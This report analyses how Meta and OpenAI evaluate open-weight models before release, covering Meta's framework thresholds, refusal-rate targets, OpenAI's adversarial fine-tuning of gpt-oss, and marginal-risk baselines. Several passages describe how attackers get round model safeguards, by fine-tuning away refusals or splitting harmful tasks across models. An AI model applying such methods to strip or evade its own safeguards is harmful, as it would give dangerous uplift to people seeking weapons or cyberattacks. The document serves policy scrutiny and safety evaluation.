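| Critical | The model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. **Stop development.** | Continued development could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, or deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. **Develop with mitigations.** |
| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a scenario. **Do not release.** | Deployment could substantially contribute to a scenario. **Deploy with mitigations.** |
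| Moderate (version 2: "moderate or lower") | The model gives no significant uplift. **Release.** | The model could not substantially contribute to any scenario. **Deploy.** |

Meta's rules have changed less than the new labels suggest. Under version 1.1, Meta would add mitigations to a model rated high to bring the risk down to moderate, and it could release a moderate model. It could also resume work on a critical model once it had found adequate mitigations. Version 2 makes the option to proceed after mitigation explicit at every level. Both versions require the remaining risk to be moderate before Meta releases the model, much as in paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments.

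The default has changed, though. Staff who want to release a model under a "do not release" rule have to argue for an exception, whereas under "deploy with mitigations" they argue about which mitigations are enough. That could matter in a close case, especially because Meta judges whether the mitigations work.

Version 2 should also catch more models. A model "uniquely enables" a scenario only if it is an essential controlling factor, and under version 1.1 this meant that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. Few models could meet such a test while rivals offer similar abilities. To "substantially contribute", a model only has to be a material factor. (Meta also changed the baseline for what counts as new harm, which now excludes help from other general-purpose AI.)

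Meta also dropped an odd procedure from version 1.1. If a model seemed able to carry out a threat scenario, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers between that scenario and a catastrophe. If it found any, it would add them to the framework as new scenarios and rate the model again, which could lower the model's rating from critical to high. Meta could then have resumed development because it had changed its own criteria, though it still could not have released the model without further mitigations.

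Version 2 no longer contains Meta's stated intention to keep releasing models openly. It mentions the benefits of sharing weights, but only where sharing them is "consistent with the processes set out in this Framework".

### What version 2 requires for open weights

Version 2 counts publishing weights as deployment, at least for Meta. It defines five kinds of deployment, from internal use to "open release", which means releasing weights externally for research or development.

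Version 1.1 was vaguer about what an open release required. Meta promised to take into account how it would release a model and what tools an attacker might add. Its examples of mitigations included misuse filters, sanctions screening and blocking users by location, none of which stops someone who already has the model's weights.

Version 2 describes the attacker more precisely. When Meta tests the mitigations on a closed model, it assumes that the attacker can send prompts through an API and use the best known methods to get round refusals. If the model is open-weight, or if Meta offers fine-tuning through an API, it assumes that the attacker can also retrain the model.

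Meta also has to test what such people could do with the model. If Meta is considering publishing the weights, its evaluators will train the model on material from the dangerous field to estimate the upper limit of its abilities. They may also train it to stop refusing requests. For cyberattacks, version 2 requires every test a closed model would face, plus tests after fine-tuning.

Meta can therefore give one model two ratings. Suppose a model cannot plan a biological attack as it stands, but becomes much better at this after a week of training on virology papers. Meta could rate it moderate for use in its own app and high for open release.

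This kind of upper limit is still an estimate, because outsiders will have far longer to retrain the model than Meta's evaluators did. Version 2 sets no minimum for the evaluators' effort, although Meta promises to report the time and resources they spent.

Meta promises to publish a "preparedness report" for every frontier release, open or closed. The report should contain the test results, the mitigations and the reasons for deploying the model. Meta also promises to update the report promptly if circumstances change enough to alter the risk assessment, and gives a move from closed to open release as an example. So if Meta launches a model as a chatbot and later publishes the weights, it can't simply reuse the original report.

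### When does a model's hacking ability count as dangerous?

Meta's cyber assessment begins with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into one small system with few defences and find a hidden piece of text. The model gets ten attempts at each challenge, and its score is the probability that at least one succeeds.

If a model scores below 75% in every category of challenge, Meta rates its cyber risk as moderate or lower and need not test further. If the model reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk as high for that kind of deployment and will not deploy the model without first completing harder tests.

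This trigger is sensitive. If each attempt independently has the same chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)^10. That reaches 75% when *p* is about 13%, so a model that fails six out of seven attempts could trigger the harder tests. In practice the challenges vary in difficulty, so a model might reach 75% by reliably solving three-quarters of them and never solving the rest.

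The harder tests are much closer to real attacks. Meta would rate a model high if, for example, it broke into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off any alerts. Meta would also rate a model high if it produced working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software, and such an attack could plausibly cause widespread casualties or significant financial loss.

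GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox would not clearly meet Meta's test. The model worked from Mozilla's fixes to exploit flaws that Mozilla had already found, whereas Meta's scenario concerns flaws that the model discovers for itself. An assessor could still reasonably treat the attacks as a warning.

If a model reaches the cyber threshold, Meta will study whether it helps attackers more than defenders and consider giving defenders access first. Meta will also retest the model with safeguards such as classifiers, usage limits, identity checks and abuse monitoring. Early access for defenders could help before an open release, but the other safeguards mostly work only in a closed release.

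### Can refusal rates justify an open release?

Meta gives an example, for biology, of what it would accept from a model rated above moderate. The model should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time on BioTIER, a test that includes requests for information that could help develop biological weapons. It should still do so at least 40% of the time when testers use a typical set of attacks to get round its refusals.

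The second figure is low even for a closed model. If each attack had an independent 60% chance of getting an unsafe answer, three attempts would produce at least one unsafe answer 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³ ≈ 0.94). Real attempts are not independent, since a model may keep refusing the same request, and an unsafe answer to one question is far from enough to build a weapon. In a closed release, Meta could also notice the attempts and block the account.

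A more basic problem is that the figures describe a model with its safety training intact. If someone fine-tunes the published weights to remove the refusals, a model that scored 99% at release could score close to zero.

Meta might be able to apply the same test after retraining the model as an attacker would. Its assumptions about attackers seem to require this, and it says it may raise the required figures when the way it deploys a model increases the risk. But the 40% figure refers to a "typical adversarial attack portfolio", and Meta doesn't specify whether this includes retraining.

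Meta could instead largely discount refusals. It would fine-tune the model to bring out its biological knowledge, remove its refusals, and assess whether the resulting model could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. If so, Meta would keep the weights private unless it had a lasting mitigation. This approach fits version 2's rules about attackers better than the refusal figures do.

A lasting mitigation would probably have to change the information stored in the model, for instance by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. Meta's examples of biological mitigations include only safety training that makes the model refuse and systems that block dangerous answers after deployment.

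Refusals in an open model can reduce casual misuse, because many people who might try something dangerous on impulse will not bother to retrain the model or look for an altered copy. Some of Meta's scenarios concern small groups with low or moderate skills, but even such a group, if determined, can download a copy that someone else has altered. Refusals are therefore weak evidence that a release is safe from the people Meta's thresholds are meant to address.

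### Llama 3.1, Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta published Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, two months after it signed the Seoul commitments and before it had a framework. The model roughly matched the best closed models at the time. In its paper on Llama 3, Meta reported a study in which small teams planned fictional chemical or biological attacks. The teams that could use the model did not do significantly better than those with only the internet.

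In an open letter explaining the release, Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and said that Meta did not want to depend on a competitor's closed technology. Meta earns its money from advertising rather than from selling access to models, so it had less to lose than OpenAI by giving one away.

Llama 4 was the first major release under version 1.1. In April 2025 Meta published the weights of two models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a larger one, Behemoth. It called Behemoth "our most powerful yet", according to PYMNTS's *Meta Adds ‘Multimodal’ Models to Its Llama AI Stable*.

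If Meta followed its framework, it must have rated Scout and Maverick moderate, since it could not release a model with a higher rating. Meta wrote in the Llama 4 documentation that it had tested whether the models could automate cyberattacks and exploit security flaws, and had found no plausible route to a catastrophic cyber outcome. Version 1.1 of the framework did not require Meta to publish the evidence behind a rating. Outsiders had limited evidence with which to check Meta's judgement that the models were safe enough to publish.

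Meta never released Behemoth, more likely because the model was disappointing than because it had crossed a threshold at which the Seoul commitments call for restraint. There is no sign that Meta found it too dangerous. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Ontiveros and Zhou, 2025) lists a "post-mortem" of Behemoth among its topics and says that Meta had been falling behind other developers. It describes Meta's loss of its lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek as the real wake-up call.

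### Why was Muse Spark closed?

After Llama 4, Meta reorganized its AI work and formed Meta Superintelligence Labs. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open source. This was a clear change of tone from his letter a year earlier.

The group's first model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026, a day after the date on version 2. Meta kept the weights private, but Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quoted Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would include "new open source models" in future.

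In its launch post, Meta said it had run extensive safety evaluations because Muse Spark could reason about scientific subjects with both peaceful and dangerous uses. It also published the *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, which covers chemical and biological risks, cyberattacks and loss of control. These risks justify careful testing, but they don't establish that Meta kept the weights private because of the results.

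A commercial explanation is at least as plausible. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes the closed release of Muse Spark as a shift away from Meta's open strategy and stresses how the model's strengths fit the company's product plans. Meta had also spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI and offered researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Investment on this scale gave Meta a reason not to share the resulting model with competitors.

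The two explanations are compatible. Whatever the motive, keeping the weights private let Meta watch how people used Muse Spark and change its safeguards. Meta could also assess later versions step by step. When it released Muse Spark 1.1, it evaluated the model in light of what it called "increased affordances", meaning more ways for users or the model to act. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* compares some of the results with the original model's.

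### Zuckerberg's case for returning to open weights

On 10 August 2026, Meta released an open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, and promised to publish the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks. In *The Future is for Everyone*, published the same day, Zuckerberg made a political case for spreading AI widely. He called a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and rejected the idea that the only safe path is an extreme concentration of power.

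Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would resume releasing "some open source models soon", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. The word "some" leaves Meta free to keep its strongest models closed. He also argued for open models as a way to challenge Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot (Fortune, 2026).

He also proposed dealing with biological and chemical threats outside the model. He thought policy should focus more on controlling the production and distribution of dangerous materials and on developing treatments faster, according to *Ο Zuckerberg προειδοποιεί κατά της συγκέντρωσης ισχύος στην εποχή της AI* (2026), an article in the Greek technology magazine InfoCom.

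Physical controls on restricted materials are a better argument for open weights than a high refusal rate. If a terrorist group cannot obtain the materials, it matters less whether someone has removed the refusals from its model. Version 2 already lets Meta consider barriers such as access to restricted materials and laboratories. But Meta doesn't operate these controls, and it shouldn't rely on better ones until governments have introduced them. Physical controls also do little against cyberattacks.

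For those, Zuckerberg wanted AI companies to give governments versions of models still in training, along with technical staff who could help find and fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The US government was setting up a voluntary 30-day review of new models, and he objected that 30 days is a long time when the technology moves so quickly, according to Reporter.gr's *Πέντε πράγματα που πρέπει να γνωρίζετε για το μανιφέστο του Ζάγκερμπεγκ*.

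Early access could well be more useful than a month of access at the end, because officials would have longer to prepare. But an unfinished model is an imperfect guide to the final one, particularly if most of the safety training comes last. A final review also matters more for open weights than for a chatbot, because the developer cannot take weights back once they are published.

The essay also announced that Meta's board of directors will approve safety criteria and have the power to decide whether new models meet them. Version 1.1 had left release decisions to an unnamed leadership team, and version 2 gives them to Meta's chief AI officer or its director of alignment and risk. Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should be solely responsible for such decisions. A board can restrain a chief executive who wants to move quickly, but this board's independence is limited because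 Zuckerberg controls most of the votes that elect it.

### Muse Glimmer

Muse Glimmer has 30 billion parameters and can run on a laptop. Meta trained it to imitate the much larger Muse Spark and released it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. The model card includes the preparedness assessment, and Unsloth, which makes software for running and retraining open models, reproduces the card in *Muse Glimmer 30B*.

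Meta writes in the card that Glimmer is not "Frontier AI" under version 2, because it is generally less capable than Muse Spark. The promise to publish a preparedness report for every frontier release therefore does not apply. Meta assessed the model anyway "as a matter of prudence" and rated it moderate or lower in all three risk areas.

The exemption is reasonable for a model this small, but the explanation does not quite match the definition. Under version 2, a model counts as frontier AI if it is likely to be more capable than Meta's existing models, or the most advanced ones, in *any*, of the dangerous areas. A model can be weaker in general and stronger in one of them. (A model also counts if Meta used at least 10^26 calculations to train it.)

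Meta tested Glimmer directly for chemical and biological risks. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, Glimmer scored 37%, compared with 43.5% for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 48% for Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3. On questions about laboratory protocols, Glimmer scored 80.2%, ahead of Gemma's 75.8% and just behind Kimi K3's 81.9%. Kimi K3 scored highest on all six tests in the card.

Meta concluded that Glimmer was unlikely to "materially enable new threats" because stronger open models were already available. That conclusion depends partly on what other companies had published. Meta also tested Glimmer on the specific obstacles that would otherwise stop an attacker, and reached the same rating. These tests are better evidence because they measure what Glimmer can do rather than how it ranks against other models.

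Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings for cyberattacks and loss of control from those of Muse Spark 1.0, a broadly stronger model that had been rated moderate or lower in both areas. The inference is probably right, but it skips a step that version 2 requires of frontier models. Cyber ratings apply to a particular kind of deployment, and Muse Spark 1.0 was a closed release. Meta promises fine-tuning tests only for models that it might open up in some way, so Muse Spark 1.0's rating may not reflect what an attacker could achieve by retraining the model.

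"Moderate or lower" is supposed to hold across all plausible kinds of deployment, but the card doesn't mention any test in which Meta retrained Glimmer for dangerous tasks. Meta offers the full-precision weights specifically for fine-tuning and research. A short retraining experiment would have taken little compute on such a small model, and it would have been more convincing than the comparison with Muse Spark.

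According to the card, Meta inferred Glimmer's ratings only in the two areas where Muse Spark had been rated moderate or lower, and ran new tests in the third, chemical and biological risks. This suggests that Muse Spark's rating for those risks was above moderate before mitigations. If so, publishing the weights of a later Muse Spark would be a much harder decision.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026. The model has 816 billion parameters, and Meta calls it the most powerful open-weight model ever released by an American company, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). It is based on Muse Spark 1.2, which was about 7 points behind the leading model on Epoch AI's index in September.

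Meta did not publish its best model. The news site Arab 48 reported in *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) that Meta's stronger Muse Wonder models remain available only through its own services. Muse Spark 1.3 was already six weeks old, and Constantin wrote in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) that Meta would not say whether it would publish that model's weights. In the Llama years, Meta gave away the best models it had released. It now seems to publish the weights of a smaller or older model, which lets it learn something about how people use a model before it loses control of the weights.

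Because open-weight models can be modified, Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training. Mint reported that Meta also announced the model had passed release criteria derived from the "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework". The name suggests that Meta has replaced or renamed version 2. Meta may therefore not have used the 80% and 40% figures for biology, and the board may have approved new criteria since.

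Extra safety training is a natural precaution, but retraining can undo it. The model's size offers some protection, because retraining 816 billion parameters takes far more computing power than most people have. But Meta optimized the model to run on two Mac Studio desktop computers, so if one well-equipped group removed the refusals and published the result, many others could use it.

The strongest evidence for the release would be a test in which Meta's evaluators fine-tuned the model for biological and cyber tasks and found that it stayed below the thresholds. Version 2 requires such tests before Meta publishes a frontier model's weights, and it calls for an updated preparedness report when a closed model becomes open. Muse Spark Open is the first Meta release to which both rules clearly apply, unless the newer framework has changed them.

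## How did OpenAI test gpt-oss before publishing its weights?

OpenAI published the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025. Before the release, it trained copies of the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that neither copy reached the level at which OpenAI's safety framework would require strong safeguards.

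Newer open models such as GLM-5.2 score much higher than gpt-oss, so it no longer shows what open models can do, but it matters here because of how OpenAI tested it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's account of the tests, criticizes developers for estimating an open model's dangers from how often it refuses unsafe requests, since an attacker can remove the refusals.

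### The High rule and a downloadable model

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of dangerous ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High in biology if it would meaningfully help novices create known threats. It is High in cybersecurity if it removes obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating a whole operation against a reasonably well-defended target.

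OpenAI may deploy a High model only with safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It can argue that its safeguards against malicious users are good enough in three ways:

- **Robustness.** Users cannot get dangerous help from the model, for example because it refuses and withstands attempts to trick it.
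- **Usage monitoring.** OpenAI catches people who misuse the model before they do too much harm.
- **Trust-based access.** The people who can use the model are unlikely to misuse it.

Only the first argument could apply to a public download, and only if it does not rest on refusals. It might hold if OpenAI had removed dangerous knowledge from the model, which the framework also counts as robustness. Otherwise it is hard to see how OpenAI could publish the weights of a High model under this rule, although the framework does not explicitly ban it.

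So OpenAI needed to know whether a hostile developer could bring gpt-oss up to High capability. The framework calls for evaluators to match the access that attackers will have, including by fine-tuning a model if OpenAI will release its weights. A decision to publish the weights of a model that OpenAI already offers as a service can also trigger a new review.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the phrase "sufficiently minimize" is so vague that it could fit any level of danger. The wording didn't affect gpt-oss, because OpenAI never had to decide whether its safeguards were sufficient. It would matter a great deal for an open model that reached the High threshold.

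### Two delays

In spring 2025, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said the company planned to release its first open language model since GPT-2 "in the coming months" (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI aimed for June, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the release. He gave a reason unrelated to safety, "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’* (2025).

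OpenAI delayed the release a second time in July, a week before the planned launch. Altman said the company needed time to run more safety tests and review "high-risk areas". Once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", he wrote in a post quoted in BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. His colleague Aidan Clark also said the model "can't be deprecated", as The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025) reported.

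OpenAI released the models about three weeks later than planned. It doesn't connect the delay to any particular test in its published results, so it is unclear what difference the extra time made.

### Playing the attacker

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. They played the role of that attacker, using the system with which OpenAI trains its own reasoning models.

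OpenAI first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. The model's refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained one copy to answer biology questions with the help of a web browser, and another to solve hacking challenges. It left out self-improvement because gpt-oss was far from the High capability threshold in that area and a little more training was unlikely to change this. OpenAI did not release the altered copies.

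OpenAI mainly compared the altered copies with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below High. If an altered copy did no better than o3, it was probably below High too. For biology, the researchers used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what someone could get from o3 by tricking it or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts.

OpenAI also tested whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download by comparing it with three open models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking.

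### Biology: good at questions, worse at fixing experiments

The table compares the biology copy with human experts on four tests. The baselines come from the study and from OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

| Test | Expert baseline | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Above |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% (a strong individual), 80% (experts' consensus) | Between the two |
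| Finding errors in published lab protocols (ProtocolQA) | 42% (median), 54% (stricter baseline) | Below both |
| Finding errors in unpublished lab protocols (TroubleshootingBench) | 36.4% (a strong individual) | Below |

The first row shows why refusal rates are a poor guide to what a model can do. The released model scored about 0% on that test because it refused to answer, but the altered copy beat the experts.

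According to Wallace and colleagues, the copy scored one point higher than o3 on practical knowledge and lower on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the copy did about as well as o3 on these and scored roughly 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with a browser.

OpenAI had filtered some hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several biology datasets. To see whether the halving mattered, the researchers also tested o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had received the full amount of biology data. They trained both models to stop refusing requests, and the two then did about equally well on biology. Reducing biology data in general therefore seems to achieve little, though this comparison doesn't show whether removing the most dangerous material would help.

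### Cybersecurity: little gained from extra training

OpenAI trained the cybersecurity copy of gpt-oss on 264 "capture the flag" hacking challenges. On a separate professional-level set, the copy scored 3 percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error.

OpenAI also tried the models in five simulated networks, where they had to chain several steps into a complete attack. None succeeded unaided. (The study and the model card disagree about whether any did so with hints.)

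Removing refusals could not help with these tasks, since the original model had never refused them. The browser did not help much either, as the cyber copy did not use it in 74% of attempts and found something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures had little to do with hacking and came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools or giving up on promising ideas too early.

Repeated attempts might make up for some of this. Wallace and colleagues estimated the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts as 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*), where *p* is the chance of success on one attempt. The exponent *α* adjusts for a model's tendency to fail repeatedly in the same way. By this estimate, gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach a 75% success rate on the professional challenges. A well-funded group could make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws on its own computers,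 but hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably attract attention.

### What outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked SecureBio, METR and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers received an early draft and unpublished details of the training data, and had an hour to question the researchers. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI reports that it acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as highly urgent.

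Some of the changes were substantial. OpenAI gave the biology copy more practice at finding errors in protocols. It also created TroubleshootingBench, a benchmark for which scientists wrote down procedures they had used in the lab that were not available online.

OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations:

- **Use stronger set-ups in every test,** by letting the model produce several answers and choose the best. OpenAI had tried this in some tests and expected little more from it.
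- **Stop using ProtocolQA to decide whether a model is High,** because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI replied that dropping it would leave a major gap.
- **Measure how far an open model could fill in where closed models refuse.** OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refuse its mostly harmless test questions, so the result would reveal little about real attacks.

The second refusal looks convenient for OpenAI because gpt-oss fell short on ProtocolQA, but the model also fell short on TroubleshootingBench, so the conclusion doesn't depend on ProtocolQA alone. The third reply is less satisfying. Someone planning an attack could use a closed model for the innocent parts of the work and gpt-oss for the rest. OpenAI is probably right that its existing tests could not measure this danger, but that is a reason to build a better test.

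### How OpenAI decided

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, reviewed the results and concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either area, even after this training. Under the framework, the committee only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The outside experts reviewed the method but had no vote on the release.

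On the second question, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. Wallace and colleagues are slightly more cautious, writing that the release may add a small amount of new capability. On TroubleshootingBench, even the unaltered gpt-oss did significantly better than the other open models.

At first, OpenAI mainly compared gpt-oss with R1-0528, which the biology copy generally beat. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the tests, and OpenAI found them competitive with the altered gpt-oss, which helped its case for publishing the weights.

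### Was it really the worst case?

The phrase "worst-case" in the study's title overstates the result. The test shows what one company achieved with a certain amount of effort, and OpenAI treats any such result in its framework as a lower bound on what a model can do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were limited and their tools fairly simple. They did not try putting the filtered biology documents back, which might have helped more than the training they used.

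In OpenAI's defence, few attackers could match its staff and training system. Its researchers also looked for easy ways to improve the model's performance. Taking the most common answer from several runs did not raise the biology scores, and none of the extra methods they tried in cybersecurity added more than four percentage points. To do much better, an attacker would probably need a better method as well as a bigger budget.

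Attackers have years to find a better method. OpenAI says it will reassess its evaluations as techniques improve, but it could not withdraw gpt-oss if a later result were worse. The result therefore needed to be comfortably below OpenAI's High threshold, and in biology the margin was probably thin. The altered copy scored about the same as o3 on SecureBio's tests. OpenAI's deep research tool, built on o3, had already come close to High, and less than three weeks before publishing gpt-oss, the company had launched ChatGPT Agent, which it treated as High.

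The tests also did not quite match the High threshold in biology, which concerns how much a model helps novices, because OpenAI mostly compared the model's answers with those of experts. A model can be worse than a virologist at debugging an experiment and still greatly help someone who has never run one. OpenAI could reply that troubleshooting is a likely obstacle for novices, and that gpt-oss cannot interpret a photograph of a failed experiment because it handles only text. A trial in which novices used the altered copy would have been better evidence, but neither the study nor the model card includes one.

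### Did the comparison favour gpt-oss?

OpenAI did not give the other open models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss added to what was already available. The other models would likely have scored higher after similar training.

A more serious worry is that relative comparisons can justify a series of releases, each only slightly better than the last, that together could take open models to High or beyond. Wallace and colleagues give this warning themselves and say that developers should also consider absolute risk. OpenAI did so, because it first asked whether gpt-oss could reach High, and it measures High against the tools of 2021, regardless of what other companies have released. It also did not need the framework's separate clause on competitors, which applies only once another company's model has reached High or Critical.

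### What OpenAI has published since

On 29 October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, according to The AI Track's *OpenAI Introduces GPT-OSS-Safeguard Models for Online Harm Classification* (2025). OpenAI fine-tuned these two open-weight models from gpt-oss to check content against rules that a website or developer supplies. There is no clear sign that OpenAI repeated the worst-case test for them. Its framework would not ordinarily have required more safety measures, because it exempts models fine-tuned from one already found to be below High unless there is reason to suspect they are significantly more capable. The exemption seems reasonable for a content classifier, since an attacker could start from the original gpt-oss anyway.

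OpenAI does not seem to have published a stronger open-weight language model since gpt-oss. In April 2026 it still presented gpt-oss-120b as its most advanced open model, and none of the models it announced between July and early November 2026, from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.1 Terra, appears to be open-weight. Other developers have taken up the idea of fine-tuning tests. Meta's rewritten framework, for example, requires similar tests before an open release.

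OpenAI has therefore not yet had to decide how to handle an open model that reaches the High capability level after an attacker modifies it. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach that level if progress continued. They thought safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks, and better public defences against biological and cyber threats.

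## May a signatory publish weights because similar models are already available?

When OpenAI published gpt-oss and Meta published Muse Glimmer, both companies pointed out that people could already download models of similar ability. This is an argument about *marginal risk*, the risk a release adds beyond that of existing tools, including other models. If a criminal can get the same help from a model that is already available to download, releasing another may make little difference.

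The Seoul commitments leave some room for this argument, because a signatory may take other models into account when it works out how much risk its own model adds. Its case is much weaker if it finds that its model exceeds the threshold it set and then relaxes its safeguards because a rival has been careless. A rival's closed model is hardly ever a good reason to publish weights.

### Where the idea comes from

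Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made marginal risk central to the debate about open models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), published a few months before the Seoul summit. They were responding to studies that showed a model could give dangerous information but did not check whether a search engine could give it too.

Kapoor and colleagues proposed that analysts first describe a specific threat, then establish how serious it was before open models existed and how well existing defences coped. Analysts would then estimate the risk that open models add (the marginal risk), how hard it would be to defend against, and how uncertain the estimate is. When they applied this method to existing research, they found too little evidence to judge the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse. So a company can't cite their work to show that the marginal risk of open models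 is generally low.

The companies soon adopted the idea in their frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, all Seoul signatories. Its survey *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists heightened marginal risk as one of four features that make a danger suitable for such a framework. A model that works only as well as a search engine would not meet that condition.

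### Fixed and moving baselines

To measure what a model adds, a company has to choose a baseline to compare it with. A fixed baseline is the set of tools people had on a particular date. A moving baseline is the set they have now, so it rises whenever someone releases a better model.

The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose that novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure 10% of the time with the tools of 2021, 25% of the time with the best model they can already download, and 27% of the time with a company's new model. The new model adds 17 percentage points over the fixed 2021 baseline, but 2 over the moving baseline of what is already available. Once the company publishes the model, the next developer can use 27% as its baseline.

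The Frontier Model Forum sees problems with both fixed and moving baselines. A fixed baseline is clear and consistent, but it could hold back a careful company while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and companies may not be able to keep to it without common standards. It also doesn't account for changes in the threat that have nothing to do with AI. A moving baseline responds to such changes, but it allows what the Forum calls "risk creep," in which many models each add too little risk to cross a limit but together add a lot. One irresponsible developer can also raise the baseline for everyone.

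The Forum leaves the choice open, which is unsurprising because its members wrote the frameworks it surveyed and disagreed with one another.

### What the companies wrote

The table compares the wording of six companies' frameworks. The entries for Amazon, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft come from the Forum's survey, and Anthropic and Google have revised their frameworks since then.

| Company | What it compares its model with | Do rivals' models count? |
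|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | For biology, the "baseline of tools available in 2021" | Not for the threshold, but they can affect the safeguards OpenAI requires |
| Meta, 2025 | "existing tools and resources" | Yes |
| Meta, 2026 | Existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI" | Not when Meta chooses which dangers to cover, but they do in its uplift studies |
| Microsoft | Available tools and information, including open-weight models | Yes |
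| Amazon | "other publicly available research or existing tools" | Probably |
| Anthropic, 2025 | What was possible in 2023 | Not for the first assessment, but they could affect the safeguards Anthropic required |
| Google, 2025 | For the security of weights, "other widely available models" | Yes |

**OpenAI** uses different baselines for different dangers. For AI research, it compares a model's effect with how its own researchers worked in 2024. Its High threshold for cybersecurity has no baseline date. A model reaches that threshold if it removes "existing bottlenecks" to large-scale attacks, and a company could argue that a bottleneck no longer exists once a rival's model has removed it.

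The *Preparedness Framework* also has a section on marginal risk, which contains an availability clause: a provision that lets a company relax its safeguards or thresholds because others already offer comparable capabilities. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

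- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

The clause drew criticism as soon as OpenAI published it (Fortune, 2025). But its conditions are stricter than those in most of the other frameworks, and OpenAI does not seem to have announced any adjustment under it.

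OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly, when its Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The group considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", meaning the risk from other companies' dangerous models, given the safeguards on them. None of the three conditions applies to this step. If the group accepted weaker safeguards because rivals had already raised the risk, OpenAI might never describe the decision as an adjustment.

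The clause may change soon. By August 2026 OpenAI was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, released that May, explains how the company meets Californian and European rules and repeats the 2021 baseline for biological and chemical threats. At its release, OpenAI (2026) described the *Preparedness Framework* as still the foundation of its approach.

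Meta uses a "net new" test to decide which catastrophes its framework covers. The 2025 text covered an outcome only if nobody could currently cause it, at that scale or for that cost, with existing tools and resources. Other AI models are existing tools, so the framework could have stopped covering a catastrophe once a rival's model made it possible. The 2026 text prevents this by excluding general-purpose AI from the comparison.

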